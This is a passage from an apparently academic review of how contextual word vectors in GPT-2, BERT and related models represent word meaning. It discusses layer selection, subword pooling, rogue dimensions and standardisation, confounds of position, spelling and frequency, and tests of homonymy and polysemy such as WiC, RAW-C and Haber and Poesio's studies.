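Many researchers use the last layer by default, which is usually a poor choice for next-word models. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tried to predict 58 properties of words, such as how concrete or pleasant people rate them, from the vectors in each layer of ten models. The last layer was never the best for any property in any model. In the five models that use only left context, the last fifth of the layers contained 0.86% of the best results, compared with 7.41% in the five that use context on both sides. For vectors taken from words in sentences, large parts of the network stayed within 80–90% of the peak, so avoiding the last layers seems to matter more than finding the exact best layer.

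However, these properties belong to word types, and a layer that predicts well how concrete "bank" is may not separate its uses well. The five left-context models were also over 100 times as large as the smallest GPT-2.

The earliest layers have the opposite problem, since their vectors mostly identify the word. Li and Subramani trained simple classifiers to tell from a vector which dictionary word it belonged to. In the English models, accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the early layers and fell with depth. Accuracy for grammatical features such as tense stayed at around 0.9 or above in all layers. In the early layers, the classifiers did almost as well when the researchers gave each word form a random label. So the classifiers can mainly read the word form from the early vectors, rather than the fact that "walk" and "walked" are the same verb.

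Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared the effects of form and meaning using 407 ambiguous words. They measured how similar the 3,072 numbers inside each feed-forward step were for the same word with different meanings, and for different words with the same meaning. They subtracted the second similarity from the first and divided by the gap between the most similar kind of pair (same word, same meaning) and the least similar (different words, different meanings). A result above 0 means that a shared form produces more similarity than a shared meaning does. In GPT-2 the result fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers, so form matters less with depth but still outweighs meaning at the end.

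That suggests the middle layers, but Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a weakness there. They studied versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce sentence vectors. At each layer, they used a classifier to identify which piece a vector belonged to. It did very well in the earliest layers, worst around the middle, somewhat better later, and worse again near the end. Sentence vectors from about 40% to 60% of the way through the models also did poorly on tasks such as classification and retrieval. The middle layers had therefore lost information about word forms without yet gaining a better representation of meaning.

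Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether a sentence's vector was closer to that of a paraphrase or to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. Failures were most common in the same middle zone and occurred in every layer, even in the models trained for sentence similarity. Results on their tests of meaning were generally best in the last few layers, though not always in the last one.

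This does not directly contradict the results for GPT-2. Rizwan and colleagues tested meaning with vectors for whole sentences and did not include GPT-2, while Scott and colleagues measured only the distance between two vectors, which is not the same as quality. Together, the studies give no reason to expect one depth to be best for every model and purpose. It is sensible to choose a layer using one set of examples, test it on another, and report the results for the other layers too. Marques and colleagues' toolkit reports every layer so that a peak in the middle layers remains visible even if the vectors for a word's different uses move closer together again in the final layers.

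Neighbouring layers can also differ sharply. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) converted each layer's vectors into next-word guesses and measured what share were real English words. In GPT-2 the share was fairly high until the second-to-last layer, where it dropped, and then rose steeply at the output.

Li and Subramani found that in GPT-2's middle layers a few directions account for nearly all the variation between vectors, because a few of the numbers in the vectors become extremely large. When vectors within a layer are compared, these numbers can dominate the cosine and hide differences in the others. Liu and colleagues rescaled the vectors so that every position had the same average and spread across the sample. In the experiment with repeated sentences, this raised the best accuracy from 64.6% to 68.4%, a gain not much smaller than the one from repeating the sentences.

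### Joining pieces and supplying context

When GPT-2 splits a word into several pieces, researchers usually take the last piece's vector or average them all. Li and Subramani, and Ait Hou and Hwa, take the last piece, while Tikhomirova and Wulff average. One reason to take the last piece is that GPT-2 computes each piece's vector from only that piece and the text before it. If it splits "embankment" into "emb", "ank" and "ment", only the vector for "ment" is computed from the whole word. The vector for "emb" would be the same if the word were "embargo" and its first piece were also "emb".

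However, the last piece's vector does not always contain all the information about a word. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether classifiers could identify a drug's group from the vectors for the pieces of its name in models based on Llama. Classifiers that used the sum of these vectors separated the groups almost perfectly, while those that used a single piece's vector did much worse.

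The toolkit that Marques and colleagues describe uses the vector of the piece that contains the word's first letter. This makes no difference for "bank" or "current", which GPT-2 normally keeps whole. But for a word split into several pieces, the toolkit would use the vector that GPT-2 computed before reading the rest of the word.

The researcher also has to decide how much preceding text to supply. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared vectors for words on their own, words in the question "What is the meaning of the word…?", and words in 50 ordinary sentences, with the 50 vectors averaged. Both kinds of context improved the predictions for all 58 properties, and the ordinary sentences did better than the question. Averaging suits a study of word types, but it removes the differences between occurrences that make these vectors useful for studying what someone meant.

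With a model like GPT-2, a word's position affects how much context the model has for it, however long the whole text is. A word at the start of a sentence has almost no context unless the researcher also supplies the preceding text. Marques and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that such a model is less sensitive to context than BERT without checking where the words occur in their sentences.

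### A worked example from Mandarin conversation

Chuang and colleagues used a Chinese model of the GPT-2 type in their study of pitch. CKIP, a research group at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, had trained it on 4.3 billion characters of traditional Chinese text. It has 102 million parameters and treats each character as one piece with a vector of 768 numbers. All the words in the study have two characters. To get one vector for each occurrence, the researchers did the following:

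1. They took the words before the target in the current utterance, together with the whole of the preceding utterance.
2. They gave this text and the target word to the model.
3. They took the vectors for the word's two characters.
4. They averaged the two vectors number by number, which gave a single vector of 768 numbers.

Including the preceding utterance matters most for the first word of an utterance, which would otherwise have no context. It can also help with short replies, whose meaning often depends on what came before.

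GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when a word's vector is the average of its characters' vectors, the first character's vector does not reflect the second character. For example, 學校 (*xuéxiào*, "school") and 學到 (*xuédào*, "to have learned") begin with the same character, and after the same preceding text, the model gives that character the same vector in both words. The two averages then differ only because of the second character's vector. Using that vector alone would avoid the problem, but it would have to contain everything relevant from the first character.

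The procedure also leaves out information that affects speech. GPT-2 learned from written text, so its vectors contain much less information about the speaker's identity and emotional state than a listener would have. Chuang and colleagues therefore rescaled each word's pitch curve to remove its overall height and range, keeping only its shape. That shape still depends partly on the tone of the next word and on how well the next word predicts the target. The vectors contain no information about the next word, and the researchers gave this as another reason for their lenient scoring.

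## How much of the difference between two vectors of the same word is about meaning?

GPT-2 gives two occurrences of a word the same vector only when the same text comes before both. "Dog" gets different vectors in a sentence about a panda dog running along a road and in one about a dog with bacon on its back, although a dictionary would list both uses under one sense. Some of the difference between such vectors comes from meaning, and the rest comes from things such as the word's position in the text, its written form and how common it is. The usual way of comparing vectors can exaggerate some of these influences and hide others.

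### Self-similarity

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, took the two "dog" sentences from a collection he used to study GPT-2, BERT and ELMo, an older model that is not a transformer. For each word that appeared in at least five contexts, he averaged the cosines between all pairs of its occurrences. He called the result self-similarity:

SelfSim(w) = (1 / (n² − n)) × Σ cos(v(j), v(k)), summed over all j ≠ k

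Here v(1) to v(n) are the word's n vectors in one layer, and n² − n is the number of pairs, counting each pair in both orders. If the vectors for three occurrences of "dog" have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the word's self-similarity is 0.8. With static embeddings, a word's self-similarity is always 1.

Self-similarity is hard to interpret without a baseline. If any two words in the model have a cosine of 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 is not evidence that context hardly matters. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average cosine between randomly chosen word occurrences. In GPT-2 that baseline was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. The vectors crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, a property known as anisotropy.

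After the subtraction, self-similarity fell with depth in all three models. In GPT-2's last layer it was close to 0, which would mean that two occurrences of "dog" are hardly more alike than "dog" and a random word.

The words whose vectors varied most were words such as "the", "of" and "to", rather than words with many meanings. Ethayarajh concludes that the variety of a word's contexts drives the variation more than the number of its senses does. This makes sense for a model that predicts the next word, since the earlier text is much more useful for that than "the" is.

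### How much one static vector could explain

Ethayarajh also estimated how well a single static vector could replace all of a word's vectors. His measure is

MEV(w) = σ₁² / Σ σᵢ²

where MEV stands for maximum explainable variance. The numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of a table that has one of the word's vectors in each row. The largest, σ₁, shows how much of the table lies along the single best direction, so the ratio is the share that this direction accounts for. After he subtracted the same figure for random words, the average was under 5% in every layer of all three models.

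The reported numbers do not seem to fit the formula. For vectors of equal length, the ratio must be at least their average cosine, because the direction of their mean accounts for at least that share. In GPT-2's layers 2 to 8, even random words have an average cosine of about 0.6, yet Ethayarajh reports a ratio of around 30% for occurrences of the same word before the subtraction. The most likely explanation is that the calculation removed each word's mean vector first, as standard software for this kind of analysis does.

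If so, the 5% means only that the differences around a word's average vector do not line up along any one direction. This is still evidence against the idea that the models give each occurrence one of two fixed sense vectors, because most of the differences would then lie along the line between the two. But it does not show that a static vector misses 95% of what an occurrence's vector contains, and Ethayarajh's own tests suggest otherwise. He used each word's best direction in BERT's first layer as a static embedding, which scored 0.315 on a standard test of word similarity, compared with 0.239 for fastText.

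### Why raw cosine misleads

The cosine is a sum with one term for each number in the vectors, so we can calculate how much each number contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) did this in *All Bark and No Bite* for 500,000 random pairs of subwords from Wikipedia. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine was 0.885, and three of the 768 numbers contributed 97% of it. In word2vec, the top three contributed about 8%.

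Timkey and van Schijndel call these numbers "rogue dimensions". Setting these numbers to zero in GPT-2's last layer hardly changed the next-word predictions, so the cosine in that layer mostly measures something that has little effect on the model's predictions.

A small invented example shows the effect. Suppose each vector has three numbers. The first depends only on whether the word comes early or late in the text, the second measures money and the third measures water. Four occurrences of "bank" have these vectors:

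| | Early in the text | Late in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Money sense | (24, 3, 1) | (8, 3, 1) |
| River sense | (24, 1, 3) | (8, 1, 3) |

The two early occurrences have different senses, but their cosine is 582/586, or 0.993. The first number in each vector contributes 576 of the 582. The two money occurrences have the same sense but a lower cosine, 0.970.

Centring means subtracting the average vector, here (16, 2, 2). The early occurrences become (8, 1, −1) and (8, −1, 1), and the late money occurrence becomes (−8, 1, −1). The cosines are now more spread out, but the first number still largely determines them because it varies much more than the others. Standardising also divides each centred number by its standard deviation, which is 8 for the first number and 1 for the other two. The three vectors become (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1).

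| Pair | Raw cosine | After centring | After standardising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sense, different position | 0.970 | −0.939 | 0.333 |
| Different sense, same position | 0.993 | 0.939 | −0.333 |

Only standardising puts the pair with the same sense closer together. If the first number had been 16 in all four vectors, centring would have been enough.

Real models show both patterns. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines with people's ratings of how similar two words are. Centring improved the match in most models but not in the last layer of GPT-2, where the dominant numbers vary widely. Standardising improved it in nearly every layer of every model they tested. Replacing each number by its rank within the vector also helped, though often less, and it needs no sample of other text.

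They then repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the five most dominant numbers. The average cosine between random words never rose above 0.25, and self-similarity was high in every layer of all four models. GPT-2's near-zero result was therefore largely an artefact of a few numbers, and subtracting a baseline could not correct for it.

These figures describe models from 2018 and 2019, but the problem also appears in later models. Liu and colleagues got better results from Llama 2, released in 2023, after rescaling its vectors in this way (see the last section).

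### Position in the text

The first position in a text is an extreme case. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the vectors of two pieces that each start a text had an average cosine above 0.99, whatever the pieces were. The average was 0.62 for pieces elsewhere.

BERT also marks which sentence each word piece is in. Its training included judging whether one sentence follows another, so it adds one learned vector to every piece in the first sentence and a different one to every piece in the second. Each layer adds to the vectors instead of replacing them, so some trace of this marker should remain in the final vectors.

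In *What do you mean, BERT?*, Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019) tested whether BERT's vectors for a word depend on whether the word is in the first or second sentence of the input. They gave BERT pairs of neighbouring sentences from books and, for each word, grouped its vectors by sentence position. The vectors in each group were closer to their own group's average than to the other group's. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a group's mean squared distance is always smallest to its own average, even if the groups are random. The gap was also smaller for frequent words, as one would expect if chance produced part of it.

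Another of their experiments is more convincing. They summed the vectors in each of two sentences, took the cosine of the two sums and compared it with people's ratings of how related the sentences were. When BERT processed the two sentences together, the correlation with the ratings was 0.36 on one test and 0.37 on another. When it processed them separately, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.59. Word2vec scored 0.37 and 0.53, better than BERT with joint input but worse than BERT with separate input. The marker may not be the only cause, because attention also mixes information from two sentences that BERT processes together.

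### Spelling and inflection

In the same study, Mickus and colleagues found that about 26% of occurrences lay closer to the average vector of another subword piece than to that of their own. They treat this as a flaw, because occurrences of one word ought to form a group. Erk asks in her slides *Using word token embeddings* whether the grouping is instead too strong. Perhaps an occurrence of an ambiguous word should lie near synonyms for the sense it has there, rather than near the word's other uses.

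Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, show how strongly a word's written form can influence its BERT vectors. They were trying to detect words whose meaning had changed between two periods, a task on which static vectors had, surprisingly, beaten BERT. They clustered each word's occurrences by their BERT vectors, then measured how well the clusters matched the word's written forms and how well they matched senses derived from human judgements. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

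| English words | Layer 1, original text | Layer 12, original text | Layer 12, dictionary form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with written form | 0.907 | 0.389 | 0.077 |
| Match with human senses | 0.022 | 0.116 | 0.158 |

In layer 1 the clusters mostly separate forms such as singular and plural. Even in the last layer they match the written form better than the senses. For the last column, the researchers replaced only the target word in each sentence with its dictionary form. This removed most of the influence of form and brought the clusters closer to the senses.

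The effect on the task itself differed by language. With vectors from layer 12, the correlation between measured and human-judged change rose from 0.12 to 0.62 for German but fell slightly for English, from 0.21 to 0.17. In the older German texts, the word *Ackergerät* (a farm implement) often appears as *Ackergeräth*, and BERT's vectors separated the two spellings although the meaning was the same. A program that looks for changes of meaning over time can easily mistake a spelling reform like this for a change of meaning.

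Laicher and colleagues also checked the word's position in its sentence, the number of proper names nearby and the period the text came from. All three had weaker effects than the word's written form. The period had the strongest effect of the three, partly because it is correlated with spelling.

### Word frequency

BERT's vectors for common words vary more than its vectors for rare ones, even when the meaning stays the same. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) used about 5,400 pairs of sentences in which experts had marked whether a word had the same meaning, as "avoid" does in "I try to avoid the company of gamblers" and "We avoided the ball". Among pairs with the same meaning, the cosine between the word's two vectors was lower for more frequent words. The effect remained after controlling for the number of dictionary senses,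 the part of speech and whether the two written forms matched.

Cosine similarity can greatly underestimate how often very common words have the same meaning in two contexts. Zhou and colleagues counted a pair as having the same meaning if its cosine exceeded a threshold of about 0.8, which they had tuned on other examples. Among the 10% of pairs with the most frequent words, experts judged that 54% had the same meaning, while the cosine rule counted 25%.

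Zhou and colleagues took ten occurrences of each of nearly 40,000 words and calculated the radius of the smallest sphere containing each word's ten vectors. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency, so a single cosine threshold for all words is stricter for common ones. They did not standardise the vectors, so the numbers that dominate them may account for part of the effect.

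Their finding complicates Ethayarajh's conclusion about "the" and "of". These words occur in very varied contexts, but they are also among the most frequent words in English, and his comparison does not separate the effect of context from that of frequency. A related problem affects studies that use self-similarity to estimate how ambiguous a word is, as Varvara, Salvadori and Huyghe (2024) do for French nouns in *Lexical ambiguity in contextualized word embeddings*. They cite evidence that BERT's vectors vary more for words with several senses, even when every sampled occurrence has the same sense. The spread of a word's vectors therefore depends partly on what BERT learned about the word in training, not only on the sentences under study.

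Correcting for word frequency is harder than noticing its effect. When Zhou and colleagues added frequency to the cosine as a predictor of people's similarity ratings, the share of variation explained rose only from 44.3% to 44.6%. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022), a survey, reports that a different remedy works, which is to discount a vector's length according to the word's frequency. Static vectors have a similar weakness. According to *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016), words of similar frequency come out closer together than their meanings justify.

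### Topic, and whether it belongs to meaning

Vectors for the same sense also differ according to what the surrounding text is about. *The habitual listener* (Erk, Herbelot and Chronis, 2023) describes an experiment by Katrin Erk and Gabriella Chronis, who took 100 occurrences of each of 45 nouns from the British National Corpus and sorted the BERT vectors for each noun into five clusters. For "fire", one cluster held destructive fires, such as a suspected arson at a shop, and another held cosy ones, such as the open fire in a pub with oak beams. The other three held gunfire, emotional or ritual fire, and compounds such as "fire alarm".

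A dictionary would separate gunfire from flames, but the burning shop and the pub fireplace involve the same sense of "fire". Someone who wants the vectors to match dictionary senses will therefore regard the difference between the shop and fireplace vectors as noise. Erk and Chronis disagree in their chapter *Word embeddings are word story embeddings (and that's fine)*. In a summary for *Mapping Word Meanings With AI*, Erk writes that the "story traces" in the vectors are "not a bug".

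They argue that the vectors record how people use a word, including the kinds of story they tell with it and the judgements they express. They draw on the linguist Charles Fillmore, who held that a word calls up background knowledge as well as a thing. "Decedent" refers to a dead person, but only in connection with a will. "Coast" and "shore" name the same boundary, but a trip from coast to coast crosses land and one from shore to shore crosses water. On this view, register and topic are part of what a speaker conveys by choosing the word.

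Topic also affects how people understand a sentence. In Erk and colleagues' example, "The astronomer married the star", the verb suggests that the star is a person, but "astronomer" also brings to mind the celestial kind. A listener who ignored the topic would not notice the pun.

The experiment supports the argument only loosely. The program had to produce five clusters whether or not the uses of "fire" fell into five kinds, and the researchers labelled the clusters after reading them. Erk also grants that people may store a much thinner meaning than the one the vectors contain. But the general point is sound, and it means the influences in this section are not all errors of the same kind. Whether a word falls in the first or second sentence of BERT's input has nothing to do with meaning on any theory, and neither does the *h* in *Ackergeräth*. "Dog" and "dogs" differ partly in meaning,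 since the plural refers to more than one dog. Topic and register are noise in a study of dictionary senses, but they may be what a study of speaker meaning needs.

How much topic affects a word's vector also depends on the layer. Chronis and Erk (2020) found in *When is a bishop not like a rook?* that BERT's last layer best matched ratings of topical relatedness, such as that between "dog" and "kennel". Layers 7 and 8 best matched ratings of similarity in kind, such as that between "dog" and "cat".

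### Controls

Careful researchers now standardise the vectors before comparing them, or at least report results both ways. The source of the averages and standard deviations matters. Timkey and van Schijndel calculated them from a corpus. If a researcher calculated them from occurrences of "bank" alone, subtracting the average would also remove whatever all the uses of "bank" have in common.

To control for position, Erk recommends giving BERT one sentence at a time. With GPT-2, this would remove context the model needs, so it is better to supply a similar amount of earlier text for every occurrence and make sure the target is never the first piece.

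To control for spelling, a study can compare only occurrences with the same written form, or replace the target with its dictionary form, as Laicher and colleagues did. Replacement produces odd text such as "two dog", which may explain why it did not always help, so the original sentences are worth analysing too. To control for frequency, the simplest method is to compare a word's occurrences only with one another. If the study has to compare different words, it should include frequency in the analysis and avoid using a single cosine threshold for all words.

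The within-word permutation test removes differences between words, but it shows only that something about the individual occurrences matters, which could be their position or topic. A stricter version shuffles vectors only among occurrences of a word that share the same form, a similar position and the same topic, and, in recorded conversation, the same speaker. If the prediction still gets worse, the vectors contain information beyond these factors. Enough data is hard to find, since few words occur often enough in one person's recorded speech on one topic to leave much to shuffle.

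## How well do the vectors handle homonymy and polysemy?

BERT's vectors usually separate the unrelated meanings of a word, such as "bat" the animal and "bat" the sports equipment. They are less reliable for related senses, such as a newspaper as a company and as an object on a kitchen table. People judge related senses to be similar to different degrees, so good vectors have to reflect those degrees as well as distinguish the senses. Researchers have tested GPT-2's vectors much less, partly because test sentences often put the clue to a word's meaning after the word, and GPT-2's vector for a word depends only on the text up to that point. Most of the studies below used plain cosines without the corrections described in the last section, so their scores may understate what the vectors contain.

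### Finding the nearest labelled example

A vector does not come with the name of a sense. To get one, researchers compare it with the vectors of occurrences that people have already labelled. The usual source is SemCor, 352 texts in which annotators marked about 200,000 occurrences with WordNet senses. Haber and Poesio's 2024 survey describes how Matthew Peters and the other creators of ELMo used it in 2018. They averaged the vectors of all the labelled occurrences of each sense, then gave a new occurrence the sense with the closest average:

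sense(o) = the sense s for which cos(v(o), c(s)) is highest

Here v(o) is the vector of the new occurrence and c(s) is the average for sense s.

Suppose SemCor had two occurrences of "bank" in the money sense, with vectors (5, 1) and (4, 2), and one in the river sense, with vector (1, 3). The money average is (4.5, 1.5). A new occurrence, in a sentence about a canoe, has the vector (2, 3). Its cosine is 0.79 with the money average and 0.96 with the river vector, so the method assigns it the river sense. If SemCor had no river example, the method would assign it the money sense, because it always chooses the closest sense that has an example in SemCor.

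That weakness matters because SemCor covers only about 20% of WordNet's sense entries. In 2019 Gregor Wiedemann and colleagues used BERT and matched each word to its single nearest labelled occurrence instead of to an average. According to the survey, this beat the latest systems on two older tests that came with their own labelled examples. It did notably worse on two tests that had none, and Wiedemann's team concluded that the method needs examples of practically every sense.

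Dictionaries define even rare senses, so definitions can help where a sense has few examples. In 2020 Terra Blevins and Luke Zettlemoyer trained one BERT-based network to produce a vector for the word in its sentence and another to produce a vector for each definition. Their system chooses the sense whose definition vector best matches the word's vector. It made 31% fewer errors on less frequent senses than earlier systems. Ordinary BERT models already scored over 94 out of 100 on each word's most frequent sense, so a good overall score can hide poor results on the other senses.

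### The same word in two sentences

The Word in Context test, or WiC, doesn't use a list of senses. A program reads two sentences that contain the same word and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both. Mohammad Taher Pilehvar and Jose Camacho-Collados built the test from over 7,000 pairs of sentences. Researchers who use vectors for this, such as Zhou and colleagues, set a threshold for the cosine between the word's two vectors, above which the meanings count as the same. A static embedding cannot do better than guessing, which gets 50%.

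The test is also hard for people. *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context* (Garcia, 2021) puts the best human score reported on such tests at about 80%, because many of the pairs involve related senses. The 68.4% that Liu and colleagues got from Llama 2's vectors by repeating each sentence is therefore about 60% of the way from guessing to the human score. But a yes-or-no answer cannot show whether a model places two related senses about the right distance apart, and a wrong answer may come from a pair on which people would also disagree.

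### When the surrounding words mislead

Garcia avoided the problem by using only clear homonyms, such as "coach" (a bus or a trainer). His dataset covers 57 homonyms in Galician, Portuguese, English and Spanish. When other annotators repeated a sample of the labelling, their agreement was 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. He arranged the sentences in groups of three, in which two target words have the same meaning and the third has a different one. A model passes if its vectors for the two words with the same meaning are closer to each other than either is to the third. A model that guessed would pass about a third of the time.

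The table shows the share of groups that the target word's vector passed in English. BERT's vectors are sums of its last four layers.

| The three target words | Contexts | BERT | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| "coach" (bus), "coach" (bus), "coach" (trainer) | all different | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| "coach" (bus), "bus", "trainer" | all different | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| "coach" (bus), "bus", "coach" (trainer) | all different | 0.76 | 0.03 |
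| "coach" (trainer), "trainer", "president" | the odd word shares its context with a synonym | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The first row tests homonymy directly, and BERT's score is almost perfect. fastText has only one vector for "coach", so it should fail every time. Its score of 0.31 presumably comes from groups in which the word had different endings.

In the last row, BERT does worse than fastText, with an average score over the four languages of 0.42 compared with 0.64. One of the English groups contains "He was watching a football match" and the same sentence with "stadium" in place of "match". The third sentence says that a game consists of two halves. BERT's vectors for "match" and "game" should be the closest pair, but the shared sentence made "match" too similar to "stadium". fastText's vectors don't depend on the sentence, so the shared wording didn't affect them.

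BERT's vectors can also depend too much on the form of the word. In the third row, "coach" has to be closer to "bus" than to another "coach". English BERT's word vectors met this condition in 76% of the groups, but those of the Galician, Portuguese and Spanish models met it in only 29% to 41%, about what guessing would give. In those three languages, averaging the vectors of all the words in each sentence worked better, at 54% to 75%. The sentences therefore contained evidence of the word's meaning, but the target word's vector was still too close to that of the same word in another sentence.

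The samples are small, with 52 to 91 groups for each English test, and Garcia tested only BERT and related models, not GPT-2. The 0.98 may not show that the vectors represent a word's meaning. Two uses of a homonym normally occur in different surroundings, so a vector that mostly recorded the surroundings would also do well on the first test.

### Ratings of related senses

Judgements about related senses have no clear right answers, so researchers ask people for ratings. Haber and Poesio's survey describes an early experiment by Katrin Erk, Diana McCarthy and Nicholas Gaylord in which three people rated how well each WordNet sense fitted a word in a sentence. They mostly chose the ends of the scale. Another three people, who rated how similar two uses of a word were, used the middle of the scale more often.

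*RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021) contains such ratings for 112 English words, 84 nouns and 28 verbs. Each word appears in four sentences, two for each of two senses, and usually only one other word changes between them, as in "He saw a fruit bat" and "He saw a wooden bat". The sentences make six pairs per word, or 672 in total, and in two of the six the word has the same sense. Trott and Bergen counted 38 of the words as homonymous and 74 as polysemous, according to whether dictionaries gave the two senses separate entries.

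Seventy-seven students rated how related two uses of the same word were, from 0 ("totally unrelated") to 4 ("same meaning"). The median was 4 for the same sense, 2 for different senses of a polysemous word and 0 for different meanings of a homonym. Ratings varied much more for polysemous words. For example, students rated "marinated lamb" and "baby lamb" as closely related, but not "hostile atmosphere" and "gaseous atmosphere".

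Trott and Bergen then calculated the cosine distance between the two uses in BERT and in ELMo. Both models put uses of the same sense closer together than uses of different senses, but neither reliably put the two meanings of a homonym further apart than two senses of a polysemous word, although the difference was obvious to the students. The rank correlation between distance and average rating had a magnitude of 0.58 for BERT and 0.53 for ELMo. On average, a student's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with those of the other students.

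They also measured how much of the variation in the ratings each kind of information could explain. The distances from the two models explained 37% together. Two facts from the dictionary, whether the senses were the same and whether the word was a homonym, explained 66%. Everything combined explained 71%. These figures imply the following split:

| Part of the variation in ratings | Share |
|---|---|
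| Explained only by the dictionary categories | 34% |
| Explained by either the categories or the vectors | 32% |
| Explained only by the vectors | 5% |
| Explained by neither | 29% |

The vectors capture a little that the categories miss, such as the difference between the pairs for "lamb" and "atmosphere". But once the vectors are accounted for, a third of the variation still follows the dictionary's categories. Cosine also tends to underestimate how alike people find two uses of the same sense, and to overestimate how alike they find two meanings of a homonym. Trott and Bergen infer that people use some kind of mental category, probably with fuzzy edges, which makes uses within a sense seem more alike and uses across senses seem less alike.

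The gap between 0.58 and 0.79 means that the vectors put many pairs in the wrong order, because stretching the scale does not change a rank correlation. The scale of cosine can therefore be only part of the problem.

The design of RAW-C may make the vectors look worse than they are. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, and Garcia's results show that BERT's vectors become more similar when the surrounding words are shared. Trott and Bergen suggest this as one reason why Sathvik Nair, Mahesh Srinivasan and Stephan Meylan (2020) reached a more favourable result. They used natural sentences from SemCor for 32 words and found that BERT places the meanings of homonyms further apart than related senses. They also compared average vectors for each sense, which removes much of the variation between single occurrences. Conversely, Trott and Bergen chose two distinct senses for every word,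 so the dictionary categories probably explain more in RAW-C than they would for uses taken at random from ordinary text.

### Regular patterns such as "newspaper"

RAW-C mixes many kinds of polysemy. Haber and Poesio (2020) looked only at regular polysemy in *Word Sense Distance in Human Similarity Judgements and Contextualised Word Embeddings*. They took ten expressions, each an example of a different shift of sense, and wrote short sentences for every sense. For example, "newspaper" can mean an organisation that fires its editor, an object that gets wet in the rain, or content that is uninteresting. Online workers rated 67 pairs of sentences from 0 to 100, with about 17 ratings for each pair.

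On average, pairs with polysemous words scored 87, synonyms 92 and homonyms 4. Scores also varied between senses of the same word. For "newspaper", two uses of the same sense scored close to 100, and the object and content senses scored between 90 and 100. The organisation sense was clearly further from the object sense. The senses of "school" also differed significantly, with the building set apart from the administration and the institution.

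The models did not reproduce these differences consistently. For BERT's word vectors, the correlation with the ratings was 0.90 for "lunch", 0.38 for "newspaper", 0.26 for "school" and −0.74 for "glass", but each figure is based on only 4 to 16 pairs. Haber and Poesio report 50 correlations across five ways of making vectors. Four were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

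Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, extended the study to 28 nouns, with several words for most of the shifts. Some of the nouns also had an unrelated meaning, such as a "magazine" that stores ammunition. After filtering, they had 5,862 ratings, which they converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the average ratings with the average cosines. For BERT Large and BERT Base, the vectors are sums of the last four layers, and for word2vec they are averages of the static vectors of all the words in the sentence.

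| | Same sense | Related sense | Unrelated meaning | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.17 | |
| BERT Large | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| BERT Base | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| ELMo | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| word2vec | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

BERT Large's cosines follow the same order as people's ratings, with same-sense pairs most similar, then related senses, then unrelated meanings. On average, the drop from the same sense to a related sense is about a sixth of the drop to an unrelated meaning, close to the fifth found in people's ratings. But BERT's scale is much narrower, and its drop of 0.04 for related senses is small compared with the ordinary differences between sentences. The cosines for the same sense and for related senses largely overlap, so a single pair's cosine is weak evidence of which kind of pair it is, though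 there is far less overlap for homonyms.

The correlation of 0.69 is therefore largely due to the homonyms. In their first study, Haber and Poesio found a correlation of only 0.21 for BERT Base across all the words. They attribute the increase to more data, cleaner ratings and the addition of homonyms, which fill the low end of the scale.

They also asked a second group of people to judge sentences that use two senses of a word at once, such as one in which a newspaper fires its editor and gets wet. Such sentences sound odd if the senses are too different. These judgements had a correlation of 0.70 with the similarity ratings, about the same as BERT Large's correlation with the ratings. BERT Large's correlation with the second group's judgements was lower, at 0.55.

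Words with the same shift in meaning had more similar patterns in people's ratings than in BERT Large's cosines. People's ratings for the senses of "newspaper" and "magazine" had a correlation of 0.89. BERT Large's cosines for the two words had a correlation of 0.65, which was not quite significant. Over all the shifts, the correlations were 0.53 for people and 0.27 for BERT Large.

When Haber and Poesio grouped BERT Large's vectors automatically, the grouping worked well for shifts between food and event ("lunch"), animal and meat ("lamb"), and process and result ("construction"), but was consistently wrong for drink and container ("beer"). People's ratings showed no common pattern for drink and container either, so that failure may come partly from the words rather than the model.

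### GPT-2 compared with BERT

Haber and Poesio tried GPT-2 in their 2021 study and then dropped it. Their sentences begin with "The newspaper", "The school" and so on. With only "The" as left context, GPT-2 gave the target the same vector every time. This says nothing about how well GPT-2 distinguishes senses when it has a clue. Whether a test is suitable for GPT-2 depends on where its sentences put the clue:

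| Test | Example | Where the clue is | What GPT-2's vector for the word can reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-C | He saw a wooden **bat** | before the word | the clue |
| Haber and Poesio | The **newspaper** got wet from the rain | after the word | only "The" |
| Garcia | We're going to the airport by **coach** | before the word | the clue |
| Garcia | the **coach** was badly delayed by roadworks | after the word | no useful clue |

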